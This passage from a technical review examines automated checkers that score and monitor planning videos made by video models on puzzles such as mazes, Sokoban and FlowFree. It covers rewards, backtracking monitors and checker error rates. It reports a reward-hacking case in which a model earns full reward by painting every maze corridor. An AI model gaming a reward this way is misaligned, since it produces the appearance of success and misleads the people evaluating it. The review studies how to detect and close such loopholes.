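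The success metric may have the same gap, because a fully painted maze also contains a connected path that respects the walls. If so, a rising success rate could hide the problem, but the precision score would expose it by measuring the share of the paint that belongs to the reference route. That score would fall to 7/11 in the small maze and lower in a large maze with many dead ends.

Precision also provides evidence that the final model doesn't rely on this trick. Painting most corridors would have lowered precision, but it rose slightly, from 80.2 to 82.1 per cent, after reinforcement learning with the penalty in place.

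The penalty discourages the trick because a fully painted maze looks very different from the solutions the fine-tuned model draws. But such a maze still earns the full reward, so the protection depends on the penalty's strength. Zhu and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.04. They show one example without the penalty and don't report how often the trick appears at other strengths.

A stricter rule would close the gap by requiring the start and the goal each to touch one other painted cell, and every painted cell between them to touch exactly two. The correct route in the small maze passes, while the filled maze fails at both junctions in the bottom row. In a maze with open rooms, this rule could wrongly reject a legal detour that runs alongside itself, but it would never reject a shortest route.

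### Training on corrected failures

Rewarding only strict success would also close the loophole in the Sokoban reward, because a single teleport would reduce the score to 0. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GRPO and found little or no benefit. On FlowFree, the success rate fell from 77.9 to 72.9 per cent. They argue that a failed video may contain dozens of correct moves and one mistake, but a single reward of 0 penalises every move.

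Their alternative, *corrective fine-tuning*, uses the checker to find the mistake:

1. The model attempts each training puzzle twice, and the checker finds the first error in each failed video.
2. The model returns to a point shortly before the error and generates four new continuations. On FlowFree, this point is at most four moves before the move that ruins the puzzle.
3. The checker keeps the continuations that solve the puzzle without breaking a rule.
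4. Training starts at the step where a successful continuation first differs from the failed video. It teaches the model to generate the successful step from the same noise that had produced the failed one.

In the last stage, let X⁺ be the successful step and ε⁻ the noise behind the failed step. Training mixes them at a noise level t between 0 and 1:

```
input to the model     (1 − t)·X⁺ + t·ε⁻
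output it must learn   ε⁻ − X⁺
```

At t = 1, the input contains only the noise that led to the mistake. Zhang and colleagues use this value for about half of the corrections, so the model often has to make the right move when the input contains none of it. They use the rest of the successful continuation as ordinary training data, and videos of correct solutions make up a quarter of each batch.

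The table gives strict success rates for the model before this training and after several alternatives. The hard set contains 500 Sokoban puzzles with longer solutions.

| Further training | FlowFree | Sokoban | Sokoban, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| More fine-tuning on correct solutions | 75.5% | 85.5% | 59.6% |
| GRPO on whole videos | 72.9% | 80.6% | 45.4% |
| GRPO on continuations from near the error | 73.0% | 81.0% | 47.0% |
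| Fine-tuning on the model's own successful videos | 83.2% | 90.1% | 61.6% |
| Corrective fine-tuning | 84.4% | 90.8% | 78.2% |

GRPO did about as badly when it started near the mistake, so finding the error was not enough to make it work. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful videos worked much better, although it uses the checker only to separate successes from failures. Corrective fine-tuning beat fine-tuning on successes by about one point on the ordinary FlowFree and Sokoban tests, which could be due to chance. It led by 16.6 points on the hard Sokoban set, so finding the error seems to matter most when puzzles are hard and complete successes are rarer.

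Reusing the noise from failed attempts also helps. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the same FlowFree corrections, the success rate was 84.4 per cent with the original noise and 80.8 per cent with fresh noise.

The corrections also work better when they come from the model itself. An exact solver can complete many puzzles for which none of the model's four continuations succeeds, and on FlowFree it supplied corrections for 2.8 times as many puzzles. But training on the solver's corrections reduced the success rate to 48.2 per cent, and the model often broke a path or stopped before filling the board. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from the solver's videos disrupted the model's ability to generate videos because they were too unlike its own. The success rate fell only on FlowFree. On Sokoban, solver corrections raised it to 86.9 per cent, still below the 90.8 per cent from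 the model's own corrections.

### Why the GRPO results differ

Zhang and colleagues say that their GRPO test on whole videos corresponds to the reinforcement learning used by Zhu and colleagues. Both groups start from Wan2.2-5B and score whole videos, but they differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FlowFree success before GRPO | 2.4% | 77.9% |
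| How the model generates a video | All frames jointly | Four frames at a time |
| Games per model | Three | One |
| Reward | Partial credit | Strict success only |
| Videos per puzzle | 16 | 4 |
| Denoising steps with added noise | 10 | 1 |
| Success metric | Their own rule tests | Strict success |

Zhu and colleagues varied the number of videos per puzzle on Maze and found that groups of four or fewer gave unreliable advantages, while results improved up to 16. Small groups also waste more data when the model is already good, because a group provides no signal if all its videos succeed. If each video has a 77.9 per cent chance of solving the puzzle, this happens in about 37 per cent of groups of four and about 2 per cent of groups of 16.

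The models' starting points also matter. Zhu and colleagues' model solved so few FlowFree puzzles that it could still learn basic features of a solution, such as keeping the dots in place, from partial credit. Zhang and colleagues' model already followed most of the rules. It solved 77.9 per cent of a largely similar set of puzzles before any reinforcement learning, while Zhu and colleagues' model solved only 7.9 per cent of theirs even after it. The figures aren't exactly comparable because the puzzles were redrawn and the success tests differ, but the way Zhang and colleagues generate and fine-tune their videos probably accounts for much of the gap.

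The two results are compatible because GRPO improved a weak model using large groups and partial credit, but failed to improve a strong model using small groups and a strict success reward. Running Zhang and colleagues' model with 16 videos per puzzle, once with each reward, would show whether the group size or the reward was responsible.

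## Checkers as runtime monitors

A *runtime monitor* is a checker that acts while a model is still working on a plan. At the first illegal step, it stops the attempt, rejects it or triggers a restart from an earlier point. Unlike a reward, a monitor affects the final plan without changing the model. The checker that Zhang and colleagues use to score videos also finds the first violation, but it runs after the model has finished, so its verdict affects only the score.

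The same parser and rules can serve both purposes, but a monitor can interrupt a model only where the model can resume. This is difficult with most video models because they generate all the frames of a clip together, so frame 30 is never finished before frame 31. Jun and colleagues instead check finished clips and restart from shortly before the first mistake, a method they call Temporal Backtracking Search.

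### The loop

1. The model generates a few videos from the puzzle's first frame.
2. The checker reads each video. If one reaches the goal without an illegal transition, the search ends. Otherwise the checker reports F, the first frame at which the video fails.
3. The program keeps a stretch of valid frames from before F, called the *prefix*, and adds it to a pool with a priority score.
4. The program takes the prefix with the highest priority, and the model generates new continuations from it. These go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

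The model works on compressed video in which one unit stands for τ = 4 frames, so it can resume only at a multiple of four. The restart rule therefore rounds down:

```
R = τ · ⌊(F − 1) / τ⌋
```

If a video first fails at frame F = 30, the 29 frames before it are valid. Rounding 29 down to a multiple of 4 gives R = 28. The model keeps frames 1 to 28 and redraws the rest, including frame 29, which had passed. Rounding never discards more than three valid frames. In mazes, the program first goes back to the frame in which the player entered the last correct cell. If that was frame 26, rounding down would give R = 24.

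Ordinary video models start from a single picture, so Jun and colleagues had to train theirs to continue from a longer stretch of video. During fine-tuning, they added noise to all but the first few compressed units, gradually raising the maximum number of clean units from 1 to 20. Without that gradual increase, the model failed when it received more than five.

Keeping a correct prefix helps because each new move can fail. Suppose a model draws each move correctly 97 per cent of the time and a maze takes 40 moves. A fresh video succeeds about 30 per cent of the time (0.97⁴⁰), but a continuation from a correct halfway point succeeds about 54 per cent of the time (0.97²⁰).

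### Results at an equal budget

The obvious alternative is independent resampling, in which the model draws 20 complete videos from the start and the program accepts any that passes. Jun and colleagues gave their search the same budget of 20 generations. For mazes, it spent two on first attempts and the other 18 on nine restarts with two continuations each. Each row below covers 300 puzzles:

| Test set | Independent resampling | Temporal Backtracking Search |
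|---|---|---|
| Hard mazes | 60.0% | 81.0% |
| Hard 3D mazes | 93.7% | 95.3% |
| Hard Sokoban | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| Hard Sliding Puzzle | 81.3% | 88.7% |
| Hard Keys-and-Doors | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| Keys-and-Doors, longer than in training | 0.7% | 22.7% |

The method helps most on long puzzles. On mazes that need more than 40 moves, it raised the success rate from 17.1 to 60.0 per cent. All 68 solutions to the longer Keys-and-Doors puzzles came from restarts. On those puzzles, 78.3 per cent of the failed resampled videos got no further than the first fifth of the route.

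On hard mazes, most of the gain came from keeping multiple prefixes. Picking a stored prefix at random solved 74.7 per cent of the mazes, and choosing by priority added 6.3 points. Keeping only the best prefix solved 61.0 per cent, barely more than resampling.

The evidence for Sokoban is weak. The gain on the hard set is four puzzles in 300, which could easily be chance. Jun and colleagues also chose the mix of first attempts and restarts for each game by comparing results on what appear to be the same test puzzles. This choice hardly matters for mazes, where the best result for each number of first attempts varies by less than half a point. But across all 600 Sokoban puzzles, the best result ranges from 76.5 to 82.7 per cent, depending on the number of first attempts, compared with 82.0 per cent for resampling.

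A monitor that tests only legality can worsen results. When the program ranked Sokoban prefixes by length alone, without testing for dead states, no setting with 20 generations solved more than 74.2 per cent.

### Restarting from a single frame

A simpler program would throw away the prefix and give the model only the last valid frame. Jun and colleagues tried this on 40 maze videos that their search had repaired. The model repaired one of them, compared with all 40 when it had the full prefix.

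The 100 per cent is guaranteed, because the test included only cases where the full prefix had already worked. A fairer control would run the full prefix again with fresh noise, and some of those runs would probably fail. In the main maze search, the first round of restarts solved only 70 of the 243 puzzles that needed one. Still, one repair in 40 is very low.

The result is also odd, because a single frame of a maze contains the entire symbolic state. Jun and colleagues conclude that the model relies on motion in the earlier frames.

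That may be true of their model, but restarting from one frame can work with other models. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, used the last frame of one FrozenLake clip as the first frame of the next, for up to three clips. On boards that need 10 to 13 moves, success rose from 16.4 to 67.3 per cent, although the chained version had three times the computing budget. They did not fine-tune their video model. When Jun and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, a single clean frame was always the first frame of a solution, so the model probably had little practice at starting from the middle of a maze.

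### Rejecting a video before it is finished

Newman and colleagues also check videos much earlier. At any point in the denoising, a program can compute the model's current guess at the finished video. After five of the 40 steps, this preview is still blurry, but it already shows roughly where the elf will go. On 4×4 boards, the pattern of movement across the cells was 93 per cent similar to the final pattern.

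The monitor scores each preview, rewarding progress towards the gift and penalising time spent in holes. The model then fully denoises only the best previews. In 400 denoising steps, it can generate either ten complete videos or 73 previews, one of which it completes. This count excludes decoding, which takes about as long as 1.5 steps per preview.

On 10×10 boards, screening raised success from 9.9 to 19.7 per cent, where a board counted as solved if either of two finished videos succeeded. This monitor is less strict than the one in Temporal Backtracking Search because it ranks candidates and doesn't need to find the exact frame of the first mistake. A separate test of the finished video checks whether the elf reached the goal legally and rejects videos in which the goal has drifted.

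### Twenty tries against an imperfect checker

Each extra attempt also gives the checker another chance to pass a wrong plan. If it passes 1 per cent of wrong plans, and the model produces 20 wrong plans for a puzzle, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

The damage depends on how often the model is right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a program that draws N candidates and submits one that passes. Let p be the probability that a candidate is right, t the probability that the checker passes a right one, and f the probability that it passes a wrong one. Then

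```
a = t·p                      right and passes
s = t·p + f·(1 − p)          passes
P(submitted plan is right) = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

As N grows, the last factor approaches 1 and the result approaches a/s, the share of passing plans that are right. More tries cannot raise the result above that share. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the same point about code checked by unit tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They found that when wrong answers were penalized, the best number of tries was often below ten.

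The next table applies the formula to a checker that passes every right plan and 1 per cent of wrong ones, with 20 tries:

| Chance that one plan is right | Some plan passes | Submitted plan is right | Submitted plan is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 83% | 7% |
| 1% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
| 0% | 18% | 0% | 18% |

A checker that looks nearly perfect on easy puzzles can therefore be wrong in half of the cases it passes on hard puzzles, where search is most needed.

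The 18 per cent figure rests on the assumption that every wrong plan has the same independent chance of passing. Suppose instead that the checker passes every wrong plan for one puzzle in a hundred and none for the others. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent, but 20 tries are no riskier than one. Real errors do cluster. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. Clustering makes the 18 per cent too high, but it also means that a second checker with similar weaknesses would add little protection.

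Video models can produce wrong plans that look like solutions. Newman and colleagues found that when a route was too long for the clip, their model sometimes moved the gift next to the elf, or drew a second elf beside the gift. A monitor that fails to detect such changes would accept these wrong plans on the boards where legal solutions are rare.

With backtracking, if the parser misreads an illegal step as legal, that step becomes part of the stored prefix and every continuation builds on it. The priority score can make this worse, because it generally favours longer prefixes and a missed violation makes a prefix look longer than it should. A false reject is less harmful, because the program just restarts earlier than necessary and wastes some computation.

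In Jun and colleagues' grid puzzles, the same checker guides the search and determines the final score. They don't report checking the accepted videos by hand or with a second program. Resampling is scored with the same checker, so neither method has an easier test, but false accepts could still inflate their scores by different amounts.

The reported counts put a limit on part of this problem. For the longer Keys-and-Doors puzzles, resampling produced 6,000 videos, and the checker failed 5,997 of them. Even if all three passes were mistakes, the checker passed only about 0.05 per cent of wrong videos. At that rate, 20 independent tries would produce a false solution for about 1 per cent of puzzles, far below the 22.7 per cent that the search solved. This limit is less reliable for restarts, because most fresh videos fail early and badly, whereas a continuation from a long prefix might need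 only one misreading near the end to pass. A review of the 68 accepted videos would show how many were false solutions.

### Boards drawn by a tool

If a program draws the board after each move, a checker has no generated image to misread. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built such a planner in *Rule-Compliant Visual Spatial Planning for Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their model chooses a move, and a tool draws a coloured circle in the new cell. As with a model that answers in text, the player can't vanish or appear twice.

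The puzzles are small mazes with an extra rule in plain English, such as "If you are standing in an orange zone, your next move must be up." A language model translates the rule into logic, and then into a short Python program called a validator:

```
Zone(t, orange) → Move(t, up)
```

The validator receives the history of moves and the symbol found in each cell, and reports whether the history obeys the rule. About 93 per cent of the validators were correct as first written, and Chen and colleagues inspected all of them by hand before use.

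A runtime monitor can reject a plan for breaking a prohibition at any step, but it should not reject a plan for omitting a required action that may still come. For example, one rule required the player to move left at least once. The first validator rejected any history without a left move, which is right when scoring a finished route but wrong when monitoring one that may still turn left. The corrected version applies the rule only once the player has reached the target.

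The system still reads images, but only ones that its own tool has drawn. A tool locates the player's cell by finding the circle, then uses CLIP, a model that measures how similar images are, to identify the cell's contents by comparing it with reference pictures. This is much easier than reading a generated frame, though CLIP could still mislabel a cell.

The rules also fail to catch some moves through walls. The drawing tool will move the circle through a wall, and Chen and colleagues rely on the validator to flag the error. But the validator receives only moves and cell symbols, so it cannot distinguish a step through a wall between two white cells from a legal step between two white cells. The final score would catch the mistake because it compares the plan with the correct route.

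On rules that were absent from training, the full system matched the correct route in 90.0 per cent of puzzles. That fell to 80.6 per cent without the validator and 38.0 per cent without the drawing tool, so an accurate picture of the current board mattered more than the rule check. The validator runs only when the model calls it, and about 37.5 per cent of the model's failures involved a missing call. In Temporal Backtracking Search, by contrast, the program checks every video.

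### What a passed check establishes

If the parser has read the images correctly, a pass means the plan as drawn obeys the coded rules, but not that the model found the plan by working through those images in order.

There is evidence that video diffusion models don't compute moves in the order the frames show them. Newman et al. and Jun et al. found that the route is largely fixed within the first few denoising steps, when every frame is still blurry. Newman et al. also added fresh noise to partly denoised videos and let the model finish them again. The new routes stayed much closer to one another than routes from different starting noise, even when the fresh noise was added after the first step.

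Xu and colleagues' model generates its pictures one after another, so an earlier board can influence a later one. A legality check doesn't measure that influence, but it could be measured by moving the elf in an intermediate picture and seeing whether the next picture continues from the new position. Chen and colleagues' result without the drawing tool is closer to such a test, and it suggests that their planner depends on the boards it receives.

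A pass also doesn't guarantee that an action will have the effect shown in the drawing. On the first FrozenLake board in this report, the correct plan is left and then up. Under the Farama Foundation's default slippery rules, the elf's first move is as likely to end in the hole above as in the cell to the left. The checker would correctly pass the drawing under Xu and colleagues' rules, but the plan would often fail under the slippery ones.

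Testing actions requires carrying them out, which Jun and colleagues do for robot tasks by converting videos into movements and replaying them in a simulator. Jun, Newman, Chen and their respective colleagues all use research benchmarks in their experiments, and none of the three groups reports a monitor in use outside these benchmarks.

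## How reliable the readings are

Every score depends on the parser and the rules used to compute it, but a paper can report success to a tenth of a percentage point without giving an error rate for the program that measured it.

### Misreadings, incomplete rules and ambiguous pictures

A *misreading* occurs when the parser extracts the wrong symbolic state from a picture that clearly shows a different one. If the model draws a clean 8 and the OCR program returns a 3, the error is in the reading rather than the drawing, and a better parser would fix it.

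An *incomplete rule* can produce a wrong verdict even when the board is read correctly. Zhu and colleagues' model earned full reward by painting every corridor of a maze. The paint did connect the start to the goal, so a more accurate parser would not have changed the reward. Rules can also contain mistakes when there is no image to read, as about 7 per cent of Chen and colleagues' validators did when first written.

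An *ambiguous picture*, such as the half-drawn elf or a sliding circle on the line between two cells, has no single correct reading, so the researchers have to choose a convention for interpreting it.

Changing a checker's rules can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. When Jun and colleagues added their undo test to the Sliding Puzzle checker, the success rate of independent resampling fell by 0.8 to 1.6 points because the checker classified borderline videos differently. A wasted slide is legal, but their prompt asks for a shortest solution, so either version is defensible, depending on whether the researcher wants to test legality or obedience to the prompt.

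It can be hard to tell from a score whether the model or the checker made the errors. With one video per puzzle, Jun and colleagues' model solved 23.0 per cent of the 3×3 Sliding Puzzles, 45.0 per cent of the 4×4 puzzles and 41.3 per cent of the 5×5 puzzles, although the 3×3 boards were meant to be the easy ones. They attribute the low 3×3 score to smaller tiles on those boards. Small numbers could be harder for the model to draw, in which case the low score is deserved, or harder for OCR to read, in which case the checker is rejecting correct solutions. Someone could find out which by watching the 77 failed 3×3 videos.

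A researcher can test the rules alone by running them on symbolic states saved by the program that renders the puzzles, so any wrong verdict must come from the rules. To test the parser, two people can each write down the boards they see in a set of generated pictures. The parser has misread a picture if both people agree on a board that differs from the parser's, and the picture is ambiguous if they disagree with each other.

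### From one step to a whole video

False accepts and false rejects can occur for a single step or for a whole video. Under strict success, a video that passes without reaching the goal is also a false accept, even if every step in it is legal.

A video passes only if every step passes, so a single false reject fails a correct video. A video with illegal steps passes only if the checker misses all of them. If it misses each violation with probability 0.2, independently of the others, a video with three violations passes 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³), but a video with one passes 20 per cent of the time. The checker is therefore most likely to wrongly pass videos that are almost right, and these are likely to become more common as models improve.

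False rejects accumulate with length. Suppose the parser misreads each frame with probability e, independently of the others, and each misreading causes a rejection. Then the share of correct n-frame videos that fail is

```
1 − (1 − e)ⁿ
```

With a 1 per cent misreading rate and 50 frames, this share is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The table lists it for other rates and lengths. Zhu and colleagues use 81-frame videos, as do Jun and colleagues for most of their puzzles, and the longest Sokoban video in Zhang and colleagues' training data has 253 frames.

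| Misreadings per frame | 10 frames | 50 frames | 81 frames | 253 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 7.8% | 22.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 55.7% | 92.1% |

To fail no more than 5 per cent of correct 81-frame videos, the parser could misread only about one frame in 1,600. The parser is also more likely to fail a correct solution if it is longer, because there are more frames to misread. On a graph of success against puzzle length, the resulting drop would look just like poor long-distance planning by the model.

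Misreadings are unlikely to be independent. A parser that often misreads one colour theme will misread many frames in videos that use that theme and few frames in other videos. If all the misread frames belonged to 1 per cent of the videos, only 1 per cent of correct videos would fail, whatever their length. With a 1 per cent misreading rate and 50-frame videos, the share of correct videos that fail could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 39 per cent, or higher if the errors were spread more evenly than chance.

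A checker can reduce false rejects by taking a majority vote over three frames that show the same board. With a 1 per cent misreading rate, two or more of the three readings are wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time, so the checker would wrongly reject a video with 50 such votes about 1.5 per cent of the time. This only works if the video holds each board for several frames. Voting also hides real faults that last a single frame, such as a box that briefly vanishes.

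A checker can be right to reject a sequence but identify the wrong frame. This doesn't affect the success rate, but it matters when a program uses the frame to decide where to restart. Jun and colleagues say that tracking failures dominate the later rounds of their Sokoban search. The checker goes back only a few frames, to a stretch where the images are already unstable, and the new continuation soon fails too.

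### When few videos are correct

Rare successes distort test scores as well as searches with many tries. Suppose 5 per cent of 1,000 videos are correct, and the checker gives the wrong verdict 5 per cent of the time in each direction. On average, the verdicts are:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 correct videos | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| 950 wrong videos | 47.5 | 902.5 |

Half of the accepted videos are wrong, and measured success is 9.5 per cent, nearly twice the true rate. If 80 per cent of the videos were correct, the same checker would accept 760 correct videos and 10 wrong ones. Measured success would be 77.0 per cent, slightly below the true rate, and about 1 per cent of accepted videos would be wrong.

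In general, let p be the share of videos that are correct, r the share of correct videos that the checker rejects and f the share of wrong videos that it accepts. Then

```
measured success = p·(1 − r) + (1 − p)·f
```

A researcher who knows r and f can solve this for p. In the first example, p is (0.095 − 0.05)/0.90, or 5 per cent. If f is unknown, a measured success rate of 9.5 per cent could occur even if no videos were correct, because a checker that accepts 9.5 per cent of wrong videos would produce the same figure.

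Reading errors distort comparisons between models less than they distort individual rates. If r and f are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − f. When r and f are both 5 per cent, true rates of 5 and 10 per cent appear as 9.5 and 14.0 per cent. The ranking is preserved, but the higher rate appears to be about one and a half times the lower when it is really twice the lower. The ranking can reverse if the error rates differ between the models, for example because one model draws more smudged pictures.

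A low score also limits the rate of false accepts, as it did for the longer Keys-and-Doors puzzles. Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned model solved 2.9 per cent of 1,000 Sokoban puzzles before reinforcement learning, so their test accepted at most about 3 per cent of its wrong videos. A false-accept rate of 1 per cent would still account for about 10 of the 29 successes. The model had only 61 successes after reinforcement learning, so one person could watch all 90 accepted videos and count the mistakes.

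In the same way, a high score limits how common false rejects can be. Xu and colleagues' model reached 97.6 per cent exact match on 3×3 FrozenLake boards. If the parser that supplies its rewards also scores the tests, it wrongly rejected at most 2.4 per cent of the runs. On 7×7 boards, exact match was 20.4 per cent, so the limit is nearly 80 per cent, which is too high to be useful. Those images have fewer tokens per cell and may also be harder to read, so parser errors could explain part of the drop in exact match.

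The usual error bars don't account for the checker's mistakes. Jun and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval for each success rate, such as 81.0 ± 4.8 per cent on hard mazes. The interval allows for chance in a sample of 300 puzzles, but the calculation treats every verdict as correct.

### Published accuracy figures

Jun and colleagues report no measured accuracy for their template matching, OCR or the checkers built on them. They do test the effect of deliberately adding errors to a checker's reference path, but only in a navigation task without a grid. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues give an accuracy figure for their parser in the main text of their paper.

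Zhang and colleagues report five results:

| What they tested | Test videos | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers for the games and VBVR-MultiStep | Reference videos of the test sets | All pass |
| Rules for the robot tasks | 540 expert videos | All pass |
| Robot state reader: which block a gripper holds | Expert videos kept out of training | 99.9% correct |
| Robot state reader: where each block is | Expert videos kept out of training | Median error of 0.6 mm |
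| Complete robot checker, compared with human labels | 140 generated videos | Over 95% agreement |

The reference and expert videos are correct solutions drawn by a renderer or simulator. Only the last row uses videos generated by a model. Zhang and colleagues say they validated all the final checkers against human judgements on generated videos, but they give an agreement figure only for the robot tasks.

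#### The game checkers

A coding agent wrote these checkers. It started from a few general rules for each task and revised the program until every reference video passed, so a perfect result was required before it stopped. That result still suggests that false rejects are limited on clean drawings, because a parser that often misread them could not have passed thousands of correct videos. If a checker had been written without using the videos, no rejections in 1,000 would mean a false-reject rate below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That limit is less secure here because the agent used reference videos to revise the checkers.

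The result doesn't measure false accepts, since a program that passed every video would achieve it too. The revisions also push the program toward passing more videos, because the agent makes them when a correct video fails. It can fix the failure by reading the picture more accurately or by loosening a rule, and a set of correct videos can't reveal that a rule has become too loose.

The game checkers don't accept everything, since the Sokoban checker rejected 474 jointly generated videos that ended on a solved board. But it is unknown how many violations it missed in the 508 videos it accepted.

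Comparing end-state with strict success gives better evidence about false rejects than the reference videos do, because it uses generated pictures. Of the 1,000 frame-wise videos, 835 ended on a solved board, and 830 of those also passed the test of every transition. Some of the other five probably did break a rule, so misreadings before the final board caused at most five false rejects among the 835. The Sokoban training videos have a median length of 69 frames, so if each frame had a 1 per cent chance of a misreading that causes a rejection, about half of the correct videos would have failed.

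The result is reassuring for long videos, but it covers only one model's drawings of one game. It also excludes correct videos whose last board the parser misread, because they would not have counted among the 835.

The checker also uses a red border to detect where the video ends. It finds the first frame whose border pixels are at least 70 per cent red and ignores everything from that frame on. If a model drew the border too early, the checker would judge an unfinished solution, and if the border were too faint, the model would continue past the solved board. Zhang and colleagues give no separate error rate for this step.

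#### The robot checker

The checker rejected none of the 540 expert videos, but Zhang and colleagues had already filtered their robot episodes. They kept an episode only if the simulator reached the goal and the rendered video passed a replay of the planned moves. They don't say whether that replay used the same rules as the checker. If it did, the perfect result was largely guaranteed. If the 540 videos were instead a fresh random sample, the lack of rejections would put the false-reject rate below about 0.6 per cent.

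If the 99.9 per cent figure applies to each frame, about 11 per cent of videos with 121 frames, the median length for the largest robot task, would contain at least one error. All 540 videos passed the rules, so most such errors evidently don't cause a rejection, probably because the program fits the separate readings into a consistent sequence before applying the rules.

The median position error, 0.6 mm, is less informative because the largest errors are the most likely to cause a wrong verdict, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how large those are.

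The comparison with human labels is the most useful of the five results because it tests the whole checker on generated videos. Agreement above 95 per cent means that the checker matched the human labels on at least 134 of 140 videos. If it matched on exactly 134, the 95 per cent interval for agreement is about 91 to 98 per cent, so the checker could plausibly disagree with people on between one video in 50 and one in 11.

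The agreement rate also counts false accepts and false rejects together. Suppose people judged 100 of the 140 videos correct and 40 wrong, and the checker disagreed on six. If all six were false accepts, it passed 15 per cent of the wrong videos. If all six were false rejects, it passed none of the wrong videos and failed 6 per cent of the correct ones. In this example, a program that passed every video would agree with the human labels 71 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many disagreements were of each kind or how many videos people judged correct.

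This error rate is about as large as some of the differences the checker measures. Six disagreements in 140 is 4.3 per cent, while corrective fine-tuning raised success on the robot tasks by 4.1 points. If the errors were equally common before and after the training, the true gain would be slightly larger than the measured one. But the training also increased visual defects, which may have changed how often the checker misjudges a video. Human labels for videos from both versions of the model would show whether the measured gain depends on such a change.

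### How to validate a checker

A sound validation would use generated videos from every model the researchers want to compare. Two people who don't know the checker's verdict would write down the board in each settled frame and mark the first illegal transition. Comparing their labels with the automatic results would give the parser's misreading rate and show how far the checker's first failure is from the real one. The labels should include a category for frames that can't be read with confidence.

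When few videos pass, a random sample wastes effort. In the example with 95 accepted videos out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 would contain only nine or ten of them. Labelling all 95 would quickly show that half were wrong. The rejected videos need a separate, large sample, because only about three in 1,000 of them are correct.

Small samples can't establish low error rates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a checker accepts fewer than 1 per cent of wrong videos, researchers need to test it on about 300 wrong videos and find that it rejects them all. For 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000.

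Deliberately corrupted boards can supply those numbers cheaply. A program takes a correct video and inserts a known fault, so no one has to label it. Useful faults include:

- a hole that moves while the elf takes a legal step
- an erased wall far from the player's route
- a second player or an extra box
- a box that disappears for one frame in the middle of a push
- a box that the player pulls
- two tiles that swap numbers

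The researchers would report the share of false accepts separately for each fault, because an average could hide the fact that a checker detects every teleport but no missing walls.

The same program can make changes that should not affect the verdict, such as a slightly darker frame, a small shift in the player's position or a different legal route. A particularly useful test is to encode and decode a correct video with the generator's own image compressor, then run the checker on the result. Xu and colleagues' tokenizer leaves visible artefacts even on true pictures of the board, so this would produce realistic flaws in pictures whose content is known. A rejection would be a false reject, unless the compressor had damaged the board so badly that a person couldn't read it either.

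For ambiguous pictures, the program can draw the elf in steps of 10 per cent until the figure is complete. A graph of the parser's results would show how much of the elf must be drawn for the parser to recognise it, and readers could judge whether they agree with that threshold.

Corrupted boards test only the faults that someone has thought of, and those faults are tidier than the ones a model produces. A model trained against the checker may produce others, as the painted mazes show. An error rate measured on the starting model's videos may no longer apply after training, so researchers who use a checker as a reward need to label a new sample from the trained model, with plenty of high-scoring videos in it.

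Error rates also need to be broken down by grid size, video length and drawing style. Zhang and colleagues' frames are 384 pixels wide, so if the board fills the frame, a cell is about 77 pixels wide on a 5×5 board and 43 on a 9×9 board. Their checkers also accept all the reference videos for 9×9 FlowFree boards and for Sokoban puzzles with four or five boxes, which are larger than any puzzles in training. This extends the evidence on clean drawings to those sizes, but there is no matching test on generated frames.

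The breakdown by style matters most when a benchmark compares models that draw differently. A checker's error rate on videos from Zhang and colleagues' own model can't be assumed to hold for videos from Veo 3.1.

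## What the method assumes, and where the assumptions fail

A checker can judge a drawn plan for a FrozenLake board because five things are true of the game and its pictures:

1. Each picture shows everything the rules depend on.
2. The objects, their appearance and the layout come from a short list that the programmer already has.
3. The rules are complete, and the programmer can write them as code.
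4. A program can compute how many moves remain to the goal.
5. A program can tell which frames belong to which move.

The checker can still detect a teleport if only the distance to the goal is missing, but if any of the other four assumptions fails, its legality checks also become unreliable.

Xu and colleagues chose tasks in which every change of state is visible. When discussing the method's limitations, they say that comparing pixels works in their "controlled setup" and leave more complex pictures to later work. In their implementation notes, they more confidently call the method readily generalizable because segmentation or contour detection could extend the pixel comparison, but they test neither technique. Better image reading would also help mainly with the second assumption, because it doesn't supply rules or distances.

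### A key carried out of sight

In Jun and colleagues' Keys-and-Doors puzzle, a parser can treat any key missing from the picture as collected, because the key can't be anywhere else. In a house, someone could put the key in either of two identical drawers and close it. Both choices produce the same picture, but only one lets someone open the left drawer and take out the key. Even a more accurate parser would fail here, because the picture doesn't show which drawer holds the key.

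Even the puzzle can't be fully checked from any single frame. Jun and colleagues also check the order in which the player collects the keys, and a frame with two keys gone doesn't show which was collected first. Their checker follows the player through the video and confirms each pickup at the key's position.

The general remedy is to give the parser memory by computing each new state from the previous state as well as the new picture. The parser can then record that the key went into the left drawer and keep that record until someone opens the drawer. But mistakes also persist, so if the parser misses a pickup in frame 10 of an 81-frame video, its record is wrong for the remaining 71 frames, even if it reads every one of those pictures correctly. Memory also doesn't help if the key was already in a drawer when the video began.

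Xu and colleagues' dynamics interpreter takes only two pictures as input, so it has no record of earlier steps. In MiniBehavior, the agent can drop the printer only if it picked it up, perhaps several steps earlier. If the pictures in between don't show the agent holding the printer, it is impossible to determine from two consecutive pictures whether a printer that appears on the table came from the agent or from nowhere. Recording in the state whether the agent is carrying the printer would solve this.

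### An unfamiliar drawing or a tilted view

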